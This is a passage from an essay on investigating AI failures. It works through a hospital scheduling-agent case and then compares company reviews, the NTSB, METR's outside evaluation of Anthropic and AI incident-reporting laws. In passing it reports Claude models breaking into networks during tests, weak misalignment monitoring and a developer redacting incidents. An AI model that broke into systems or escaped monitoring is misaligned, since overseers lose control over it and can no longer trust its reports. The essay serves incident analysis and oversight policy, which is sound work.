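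> The agent cancelled an urgent appointment because of a highly unusual combination of bookings. This is the only known error of its kind in 400,000 bookings. We have instructed the agent never to cancel urgent appointments and reminded staff to check its work.

All of this could be true, but whether this was the "only known error" depends on how hard the hospital looked for others. The review also doesn't explain what was unusual about the bookings or why it mattered.

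### Counting the failures

The hospital should first save the agent's model version, instructions and permissions, along with the appointment list it read. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), an American guide to root cause analysis in health care, tells hospitals to preserve evidence and set aside any equipment involved. AI systems can change faster than most hospital equipment. In *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026), QCon San Francisco's summary of a conference talk, software incident investigator Vanessa Huerta Granda points out that a system may already have changed by the time investigators act on what they have learned.

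The investigator then writes two unfinished sentences: "This happened ___ times in ___ bookings of this kind" and "This happened because ___."

To find the count, she searches for every urgent appointment that the agent cancelled without a request from a patient or clinician. This search is better than looking for cases that resemble the man's, because it doesn't depend on her guess about which details matter. The agent cancelled 620 urgent appointments during the year. The records contain a request for 608 of them, which leaves 12 without one.

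The hospital's telephone records show that nine of the 12 patients rang to ask what had happened to their appointments. Staff rebooked them and logged each call as a "patient query". Two others missed the cancellation message and turned up anyway, and the clinic saw them. So there had been 11 near misses, the earliest ten months before the man's cancellation.

*Howie*, a guide to investigating software incidents by Maguire, Jones and Huerta Granda, recommends searching all relevant chat channels, not just the incident's main one, by keyword and ticket number. User complaints can also reveal faults that a company's own tests miss. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the problems to three changes, and according to InfoQ (2026), neither the company's internal tests nor its staff's own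 use of the tool had caught any of them. The evidence for searching comes from cases like this and the disasters that Kroll and colleagues describe, so it does not show how often a search finds anything.

All 12 patients had a second appointment in the same department within two weeks of the urgent one. The investigator can now calculate the frequency for several reference classes:

| Reference class | Wrong cancellations | Rate |
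|---|---|---|
| All bookings, before the search | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| All bookings, after the search | 12 in 400,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Urgent appointments | 12 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Urgent appointments within two weeks of another in the same department | 12 in 200 | 1 in 17 |

The last row is the most useful for finding the cause, while the second row gives managers a better idea of how often to expect the failure overall. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring AI failure should count as one incident or many as an open problem. The hospital can avoid the problem by reporting both numbers, one type of failure and 12 cancellations.

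### Rerunning the case

The investigator next gives a copy of the agent a set of invented records that match the man's, and runs it 500 times. She then changes one condition at a time, running it another 500 times after each change.

| Change | Runs in which the agent cancelled the urgent appointment |
|---|---|
| None | 31 (6.2%) |
| Different name and age | 28 (5.6%) |
| Second appointment in another department | 0 |
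| No instruction to cancel duplicates | 0 |
| Appointment list shows which appointments are urgent | 2 (0.4%) |
| New instruction never to cancel urgent appointments | 29 (5.8%) |

The hospital had told the agent to free up appointments by cancelling duplicates, but the list it read did not show which appointments were urgent. The agent sometimes treated an urgent examination and a routine check-up as duplicates and cancelled the examination. The weak review's new instruction makes no measurable difference, because the agent still cannot tell which appointments are urgent.

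She needs this many runs because the failure is intermittent. With ten runs, she would have a 53 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Even 500 runs without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to 0.6 per cent, by the rule of three. The best evidence for this step comes from Anthropic's reruns of its own incidents, which cast doubt on an explanation and a fix that had both seemed reasonable.

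An investigator who looks for patterns will also find some that mean nothing. Suppose five of the 12 cancellations happened on a Monday. If cancellations are equally likely on each of five weekdays, five or more of the 12 will fall on the same day about 35 per cent of the time. Reruns can mislead her too. If she uses them to test 20 irrelevant details, each with a 5 per cent chance of appearing to matter, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will.

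Before calling a failure rare, a reviewer can write down which details she expects to matter, then repeat any promising result with fresh runs. Someone investigating a plane crash can't repeat the flight 500 times, but for many AI systems this is easy. The guide by Maguire and colleagues mentions teams that record when someone proposes a contributing factor and when someone proves or disproves it, which also preserves the ideas that turned out to be wrong.

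The reruns do not explain why the list left out urgency. Interviews reveal that the supplier had designed the list for dental practices, which did not use an urgency category, and that nobody at the hospital had checked it before launch. An investigator who stopped at the duplicate instruction would miss this, but one using CAST would probably find it by examining the control structure.

### Choosing and testing a fix

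Deleting the duplicate instruction would probably prevent these 12 cancellations, but the agent might still lose urgent appointments in other ways. The investigator therefore states a safety constraint that covers all of these cases: nothing may cancel an urgent appointment unless the patient or a clinician has asked. The hospital can enforce this by making the booking software reject any other attempt by the agent to cancel one.

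She then tests the block on cases slightly different from the man's. With three appointments in the same department, it works every time. But in 17 of 500 runs with another arrangement of bookings, the agent moves the urgent appointment to a date four months away, which the software allows because it isn't a cancellation. The block has to cover delays too. It also fails when a doctor mentions urgency only in a letter and leaves the urgency field blank, so the hospital makes that field compulsory. Rerunning only the man's case would have revealed neither problem.

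The National Patient Safety Foundation grades fixes using a hierarchy that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed in 2001. The Hong Kong and Australian hospital studies also based their grades on it. Each review should recommend at least one fix graded stronger or intermediate. Every fix needs a deadline, a measure of success and one person responsible, because a committee would dilute accountability.

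| Fix | Grade | What the hospital measures |
|---|---|---|
| Software stops the agent from cancelling or delaying urgent appointments without a request | Stronger | Urgent appointments lost or delayed |
| The agent's list shows urgency | Intermediate | Attempts that the software blocks |
| Staff double-check the agent's cancellations | Weaker | Share of cancellations checked |

The best support for this ranking is *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a review of 100 studies. Engineering controls, such as guards on machines, prevented more injuries than other approaches, especially when nobody had to decide to use them. Safety training was less effective, and the reviewers found it ineffective without other measures. But the studies concerned workplace injuries rather than software failures, and only about a third were high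 quality.

*Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) questions whether such a hierarchy suits health care. Of the 42 safety measures studied, all planned by four British hospital teams, 35 fell into the weakest category, which included measures as different as noticeboards and extra senior nurses. Liberati and colleagues argue that a measure's fit with the hazard can matter more than its rank. If doctors had left the urgency field blank because nobody had shown them how to use it, training might be the right answer.

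The grades also vary between hierarchies. Liberati and colleagues classed prescribing software that requires a pharmacist's check as intermediate, but the Veterans Affairs hierarchy puts controls that force a correct action in the strongest group. A grade is therefore a rough prediction of a fix's effect. When investigators can rerun an AI system, they can often measure that effect directly, as with the new instruction that changed nothing.

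### Checking whether the failure returns

The American Society for Health Care Risk Management (ASHRM, 2025) advises hospitals to hold a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the final review meeting and to confirm that staff have kept up the changes for 12 to 18 months. Sixty days would be too short to judge the scheduling agent's fixes by results alone. If the fixes had done nothing and wrong cancellations continued at the old rate of one a month, there would still be a 14 per cent chance of seeing none in two months.

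Three months without a failure would be reasonable evidence that the rate had fallen. If the hospital had accepted its original estimate of one failure a year, it would have needed three years without a failure to reach the same confidence. The hospital can learn sooner by counting the attempts that the software blocks, because that count includes the agent's mistakes even when they no longer harm anybody.

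Tracking is also the only way to learn whether reviews are worth doing, but the hospital studies in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* did not comprehensively report whether incidents recurred.

### When the cause is unknown

Suppose instead that the hospital had updated the agent before anyone saved a copy, and the new version handled all 500 reruns correctly. The review should then report the cause as unknown and list the explanations investigators tested and the records they lacked.

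The National Patient Safety Foundation treats a review that finds no contributing factors as showing a warning sign of failure. The concern is reasonable, since Bowditch and colleagues found no contributing factors listed in 23 per cent of the Australian investigations they examined. But demanding a cause every time encourages investigators to supply a weak one. Readers can use the list of tests to tell whether the cause remained unknown after a proper investigation or the investigation was never finished.

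The hospital could still install the block, because the block works whatever the agent's reason for cancelling. But the hospital could not promise that the failure would stay rare, because it would not know which conditions cause the failure or how common those conditions might become.

### The better conclusion

With the saved copy and the reruns, the hospital can write something much more useful than the weak review:

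> In one year, the agent cancelled 12 urgent appointments without a request, out of 400,000 bookings. All 12 were among the 200 urgent appointments that fell within two weeks of another in the same department. We told the agent to cancel duplicates, but its appointment list did not show urgency. The supplier designed the list for dental practices, and we did not check it before launch. In tests of the man's case, the agent cancelled the urgent appointment about 6 per cent of the time, and we do not know why it cancelled the urgent appointment in some runs and the routine one in others. Nine patients rang us about missing appointments, but we logged their calls as queries and did not investigate. The booking software now stops the agent from cancelling or delaying an urgent appointment unless a patient or clinician has asked. The agent's list now shows urgency, and doctors must complete the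 urgency field. The head of outpatient services will report blocked attempts every month for 18 months.

The hospital could add that the failure affected only one booking in 33,000. That figure would be accurate, and nobody could mistake it for the cause.

### Too many incidents and too little access

Organisations with many incidents may object to the time required. Four of the studies in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* reported how long hospital investigations took, and the times ranged from 3 to 90 hours. At 90 hours each, separate reviews of the 12 cancellations would take 1,080 hours. One review of all 12 would take far less time and would be more likely to reveal the pattern.

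The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends grouping frequent kinds of near miss and reviewing each group every three or six months. It says hospitals needn't fear an unmanageable workload, because they can prioritise. This may be too optimistic for an AI company with thousands of potentially serious near misses a week. Such a company could review a random sample from each group, which would prevent it from choosing only the failures it already understands.

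Privacy is harder to deal with. The rules that hampered Anthropic's 2025 investigation applied particularly to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, according to its postmortem (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such rules protect users but can hide precursors. The hospital's investigator partly avoids the problem because her first search uses only three fields: whether an appointment was urgent, who cancelled it and whether anyone had asked. A small authorised team then needs to read only 12 patients' records, and the reruns use invented records. Removing names from a larger set of records would protect patients less reliably, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way.

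A chatbot company may have no equivalent fields to search. It can ask users who complain for permission to read their conversations, but this will miss users who never complain. If the company deletes its logs after a month, its review should give the exposure for that month alone. A hospital with only one month of records would have a 37 per cent chance of finding no wrong cancellations, even at a rate of 12 a year.

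### When a short review is enough

Software companies often use severity to decide which incidents get a full review. Atlassian's *Incident management for high-velocity teams* requires a postmortem for every incident at severity level 2 or above. Maguire and colleagues suggest a more thorough investigation for severe incidents, very public ones and substantial near misses. A threshold like this can overlook important warnings if severity means only the harm that happened, such as the calls from the nine patients who rang the hospital and came to no harm.

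The matrix used alongside the hierarchy to choose incidents, which the National Patient Safety Foundation also takes from Veterans Affairs, avoids this by rating each incident on its actual harm or a reasonable worst case, whichever is worse. In one example, a patient slides off a shower chair and X-rays show no fracture, but the fall still gets a full review because similar falls have killed people. The matrix requires a full review of anything that could cause death or major permanent harm, even if it might happen only once in 5 to 30 years. At the next level of severity, only events likely to happen several times a year qualify automatically. Rarity can therefore justify a shorter review of a moderately serious problem, but not of a potentially fatal one.

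These frequencies are for a single hospital, so they could mislead the supplier of an AI agent used at many. If 100 hospitals use the same agent and each can expect a failure once in 20 years, the supplier should expect five failures a year. The supplier should use this total when deciding how thoroughly to investigate.

For AI incidents, a short review is enough in either of two situations:

- The reasonable worst case is minor, such as a routine appointment that the agent moves by a day.
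- A full review has already explained the failure, this case happened before the fix was due, and the failure has not become more frequent.

Anything else needs a full review, either alone or as part of a group. A failure that returns after the fix also needs one, because the explanation or the fix was probably wrong. Even a short review should include a count and a search for earlier cases, because otherwise the organisation can't know whether it has seen the failure before.

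This rule is based on argument and hospital practice, not on a trial. It would have led to a full review after the first phone call about a missing urgent appointment, because the reasonable worst case was a missed cancer. The hospital would then have had ten months to find the fault before it harmed anyone.

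## Who should investigate AI failures, and what do the rules require?

The hospital in the previous section could rerun its scheduling agent thousands of times because it had a copy of the agent and all the records. Outsiders have neither unless the company chooses to share them or is legally required to. But a company that investigates itself also chooses which questions to ask, and that choice can hide causes as effectively as missing evidence does.

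### Reviews that the company commissions

Koopman notes that Cruise's lawyers at Quinn Emanuel and its outside engineers at Exponent both left safety engineering and operational safety practices out of the scope of their reports. He describes the lawyers' 109-page report as largely about who knew what and who told whom.

These limits shaped the findings. The lawyers blamed Cruise's loss of its permits on poor leadership, mistaken judgements and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Exponent examined how the car came to drag the woman. Besides the misclassified collision, it identified a mapping error that helped set the car moving, and noted that the car had not predicted that she would come back into its lane. Neither firm had to find out who at Cruise had approved a car that could drive on without waiting for remote staff, or what tests it had passed first. Working from the same two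 reports, Koopman concluded that Cruise needed fundamental changes to its technology, its operating procedures and its response to crises.

Regulators believed Cruise had misled them, so it had good reason to hire lawyers, and the lawyers severely criticised its leaders. But someone who treated the two reports as a complete investigation could conclude that Cruise's main problem was communication. A company can reduce this risk by commissioning a safety investigation separately from the legal one and publishing the instructions for each.

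### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB is independent of the agencies that regulate transport. It decides what to examine and can subpoena evidence, but it cannot fine a company, order a recall or change a rule.

The board still needs the companies' technical knowledge, which it gets by making them parties to the investigation. A party is an organisation, such as a manufacturer, an operator or a trade union, that lends the board qualified staff. The board does not accept lawyers or insurers in this role. Parties help gather the facts and may propose findings, but the board's own staff write the analysis, and its members (at most five) vote on the probable cause. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries and found that the board's lack of regulatory power makes organisations more willing to take part.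 Organisations that take part also gain access to information about the accident.

A party must let the board control what becomes public. In 2018, after a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, Tesla published information suggesting that the driver had ignored warnings. The board removed Tesla as a party for releasing material that investigators had not yet checked, though Tesla said it had already withdrawn. Two years later, the board's statement of probable cause listed first that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, then the driver's distraction and overreliance on Autopilot.

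Even an independent investigator may explain a failure narrowly. In the Uber crash, the National Transportation Safety Board put the operator's inattention first and Uber's failings second. RAND researchers who studied the board around 2000 also warned that parties expecting lawsuits have a reason to steer an investigation.

Nobody has to follow the board's recommendations. The board tracks whether each recipient has replied and whether the reply is acceptable, and Koopman lists six recommendations since 2015 for which the board rated the response from NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable. A final report usually takes 12 to 24 months. But the board can investigate events in which nobody was hurt, as it did with Waymo's school bus violations, and Koopman points out that the board's findings can help other companies, which would never see Waymo's internal review.

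### What METR could see

Some AI developers now give outside evaluators more access than the public has, though these evaluators have less authority than a public board. In October 2026 METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company assessed the dangers from its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and only secondarily to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

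They could read an internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another incident that Anthropic redacted completely from a public risk report, although Claude judged it among the most informative about the model's alignment.

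However, METR was checking Anthropic's argument and did not collect its own evidence for this review, so it would have missed any incident that Anthropic had overlooked. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it removed nothing.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and that it had no veto over their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news site's report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). METR used its greater access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

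A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf to supply the redacted material and acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". As the evaluators gained more access, outsiders therefore had to take more of the evaluators' conclusions on trust.

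Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR should not investigate because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, and it is too close to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

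Gyges is right about the structure, but METR has disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Preparing for an outside investigation can also help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that such preparations led the company to discover the January break-in.

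| | Commissioned review (Cruise) | Public board (NTSB) | Outside evaluator (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The company | The board | The evaluator and the company, by agreement |
| How investigators get evidence | The company provides it | Subpoenas and help from the parties | The agreement allows it |
| Who can withhold findings | The company | The board, within legal limits on releasing trade secrets | The company, for confidential information |
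| Causes most likely to be missing | Decisions outside the brief | Anything the board ranks below the last human error | Anything the company did not record or share |

### What the reporting rules require

Wei and Heim found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted incident reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. New York passed its own law the following month. The table covers the main European and American rules, along with the UK's law on automated vehicles and a voluntary international framework.

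| Rule | Does it cover near misses? | What must somebody say about causes? | Could "a rare event" be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | The provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Only as supporting data | The developer provides a root cause analysis | No |
| California's SB 53 | Only some cases of deception by a model | The developer describes the incident briefly | Yes, as nobody has to give a cause |
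| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Yes, for the same reason |
| OECD common reporting framework | Not under its definition of an incident | Mostly a description of the event, the harm and the system | Probably |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Apparently, if inspectors choose | Public inspectors investigate | No, as the company does not decide the finding |

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Sidhu and colleagues list its reporting deadlines as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious incidents. A provider can submit an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect later work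 on the causes. This requirement supports the hospital's first step, saving the system.

The European Commission published a draft form for these reports in September 2025. The reporting duty in Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The reporting duty would have little to apply to before those dates.

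The EU's code of practice has the most demanding wording on causes. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can voluntarily sign it to help show that they comply with a separate part of the Act. Signatories agree to explain which outputs led to a serious incident and what contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. They also agree to report related patterns, such as data on near misses. A company that reported only that the circumstances were unusual would leave out almost all of this information.

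SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. The developer of a frontier model (one trained with very large amounts of computing power) has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and, as Sidhu and colleagues note, uses the same definition of an incident.

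That definition includes a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. The break-ins by Claude models caused neither, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report them under this part of the law, even though they revealed much about how the models behave. A model's deception of its developer can qualify before any harm occurs, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

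The OECD's framework, published in 2025, has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for anyone who adopts it. It is mainly meant to make reports from different countries comparable. By contrast, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to appoint inspectors to understand and reduce the risks of automated vehicles, so the company does not write the official explanation. The inspectors' purpose does not include establishing blame or liability. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so there are no investigations to judge it by yet.

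Short deadlines also limit what companies can report about causes. Anthropic, for example, withdrew part of its first explanation of the break-ins 41 days after publishing it. A report due within 15 days will often contain a guess about the cause. This does little harm if the company has to send a corrected account later, as the EU code requires, but California and New York do not routinely ask for one.

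Perhaps none of these rules applies to the hospital's scheduling agent. An agent that only books appointments may not count as high-risk in the EU, and 11 of its 12 wrong cancellations were near misses. The American laws apply to developers of frontier models and to much larger harms. Rules on patient safety might require the hospital to investigate the delayed diagnosis, but they would not necessarily require the agent's supplier to tell other hospitals what went wrong.

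### Proposals for an investigation board

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board for the United States, partly modelled on the NTSB. In 2024 Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, researchers at Georgetown University, recommended an independent investigation agency, along with mandatory, voluntary and public reporting of AI incidents.

Lawmakers depend heavily on what companies tell them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress attributing its models' break-ins to "the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from that claim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled it better. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, said it is critical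 that policymakers have reliable facts about what AI systems have done. Painter is METR's president, so he has an interest in outside evaluation, but a board could supply such facts without needing a developer's permission.

The closest precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the American government created in 2022. The board examined how Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read officials' email. Microsoft had published a probable explanation for the theft in September 2023. It admitted to the board in November that this explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board had no power to compel evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. In January 2025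 the new administration dismissed all the board's members. The case is good evidence that outsiders can correct a software company's account of a cause, and that a board without a secure legal basis may not last.

### Protected reports of near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

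The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting to an agency that is not a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, but NASA runs the system and can promise anonymity. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

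A similar system for AI could let an engineer at one company learn that another had already seen the same failure. This would make it easier to check claims that a failure is unprecedented, but the reports could not be used to calculate a failure rate. NASA warns against estimating frequencies from its own reports because people choose whether to submit them.

Wei and Heim argue that learning and accountability often require opposite reporting designs, since people are less likely to volunteer reports if they might face a fine. A government could therefore run a confidential system for near misses and a separate mandatory one for serious harm. Existing public databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, not from the companies that have the logs.

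### The case against

An AI board would struggle to find staff. Few people can rerun a frontier model and interpret the results, and most of them probably work for the companies the board would investigate. The party system would help because the developer would lend its engineers, but the board would still need enough experts of its own to notice when those engineers are wrong. It could start by investigating a few severe incidents a year and borrow specialists from universities and from government bodies such as AISI.

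Companies would also object to revealing trade secrets. Anthropic's redactions show this is a real obstacle, since an explanation of how a model behaves may include how its developer trained it. American law lets the NTSB see trade secrets but restricts what it can publish, with an exception for protecting health and safety. An AI board could work under the same rule. Readers would still have to trust the board on some points, but the company would no longer decide what to withhold from them.

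Fear of lawsuits might make engineers say less. Federal law bars the NTSB's conclusions from civil claims for damages but lets claimants use the underlying facts. Extending this protection to AI investigations would make it less risky for engineers to speak openly, though victims could reasonably object if companies used it to keep evidence from them. The protection should therefore cover the investigating board's analysis and voluntary near-miss reports, but not the original logs.

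Existing agencies may already have jurisdiction over an AI failure. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating Waymo's school bus violations, and a third inquiry would probably add delay without new evidence. An AI board would be more useful for incidents with no obvious investigator, such as an agent breaking into a company's network during a test. For incidents involving cars or medical devices, the board could lend experts to the agency already in charge.

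The hardest problem may be speed. If an AI board took as long as the NTSB, the developer might have replaced the model several times before the final report. The board would need the power to make the developer preserve the model and its records immediately, and it would have to publish preliminary findings early. The NTSB issues preliminary reports within about 30 days, which usually describe the facts without giving a probable cause.
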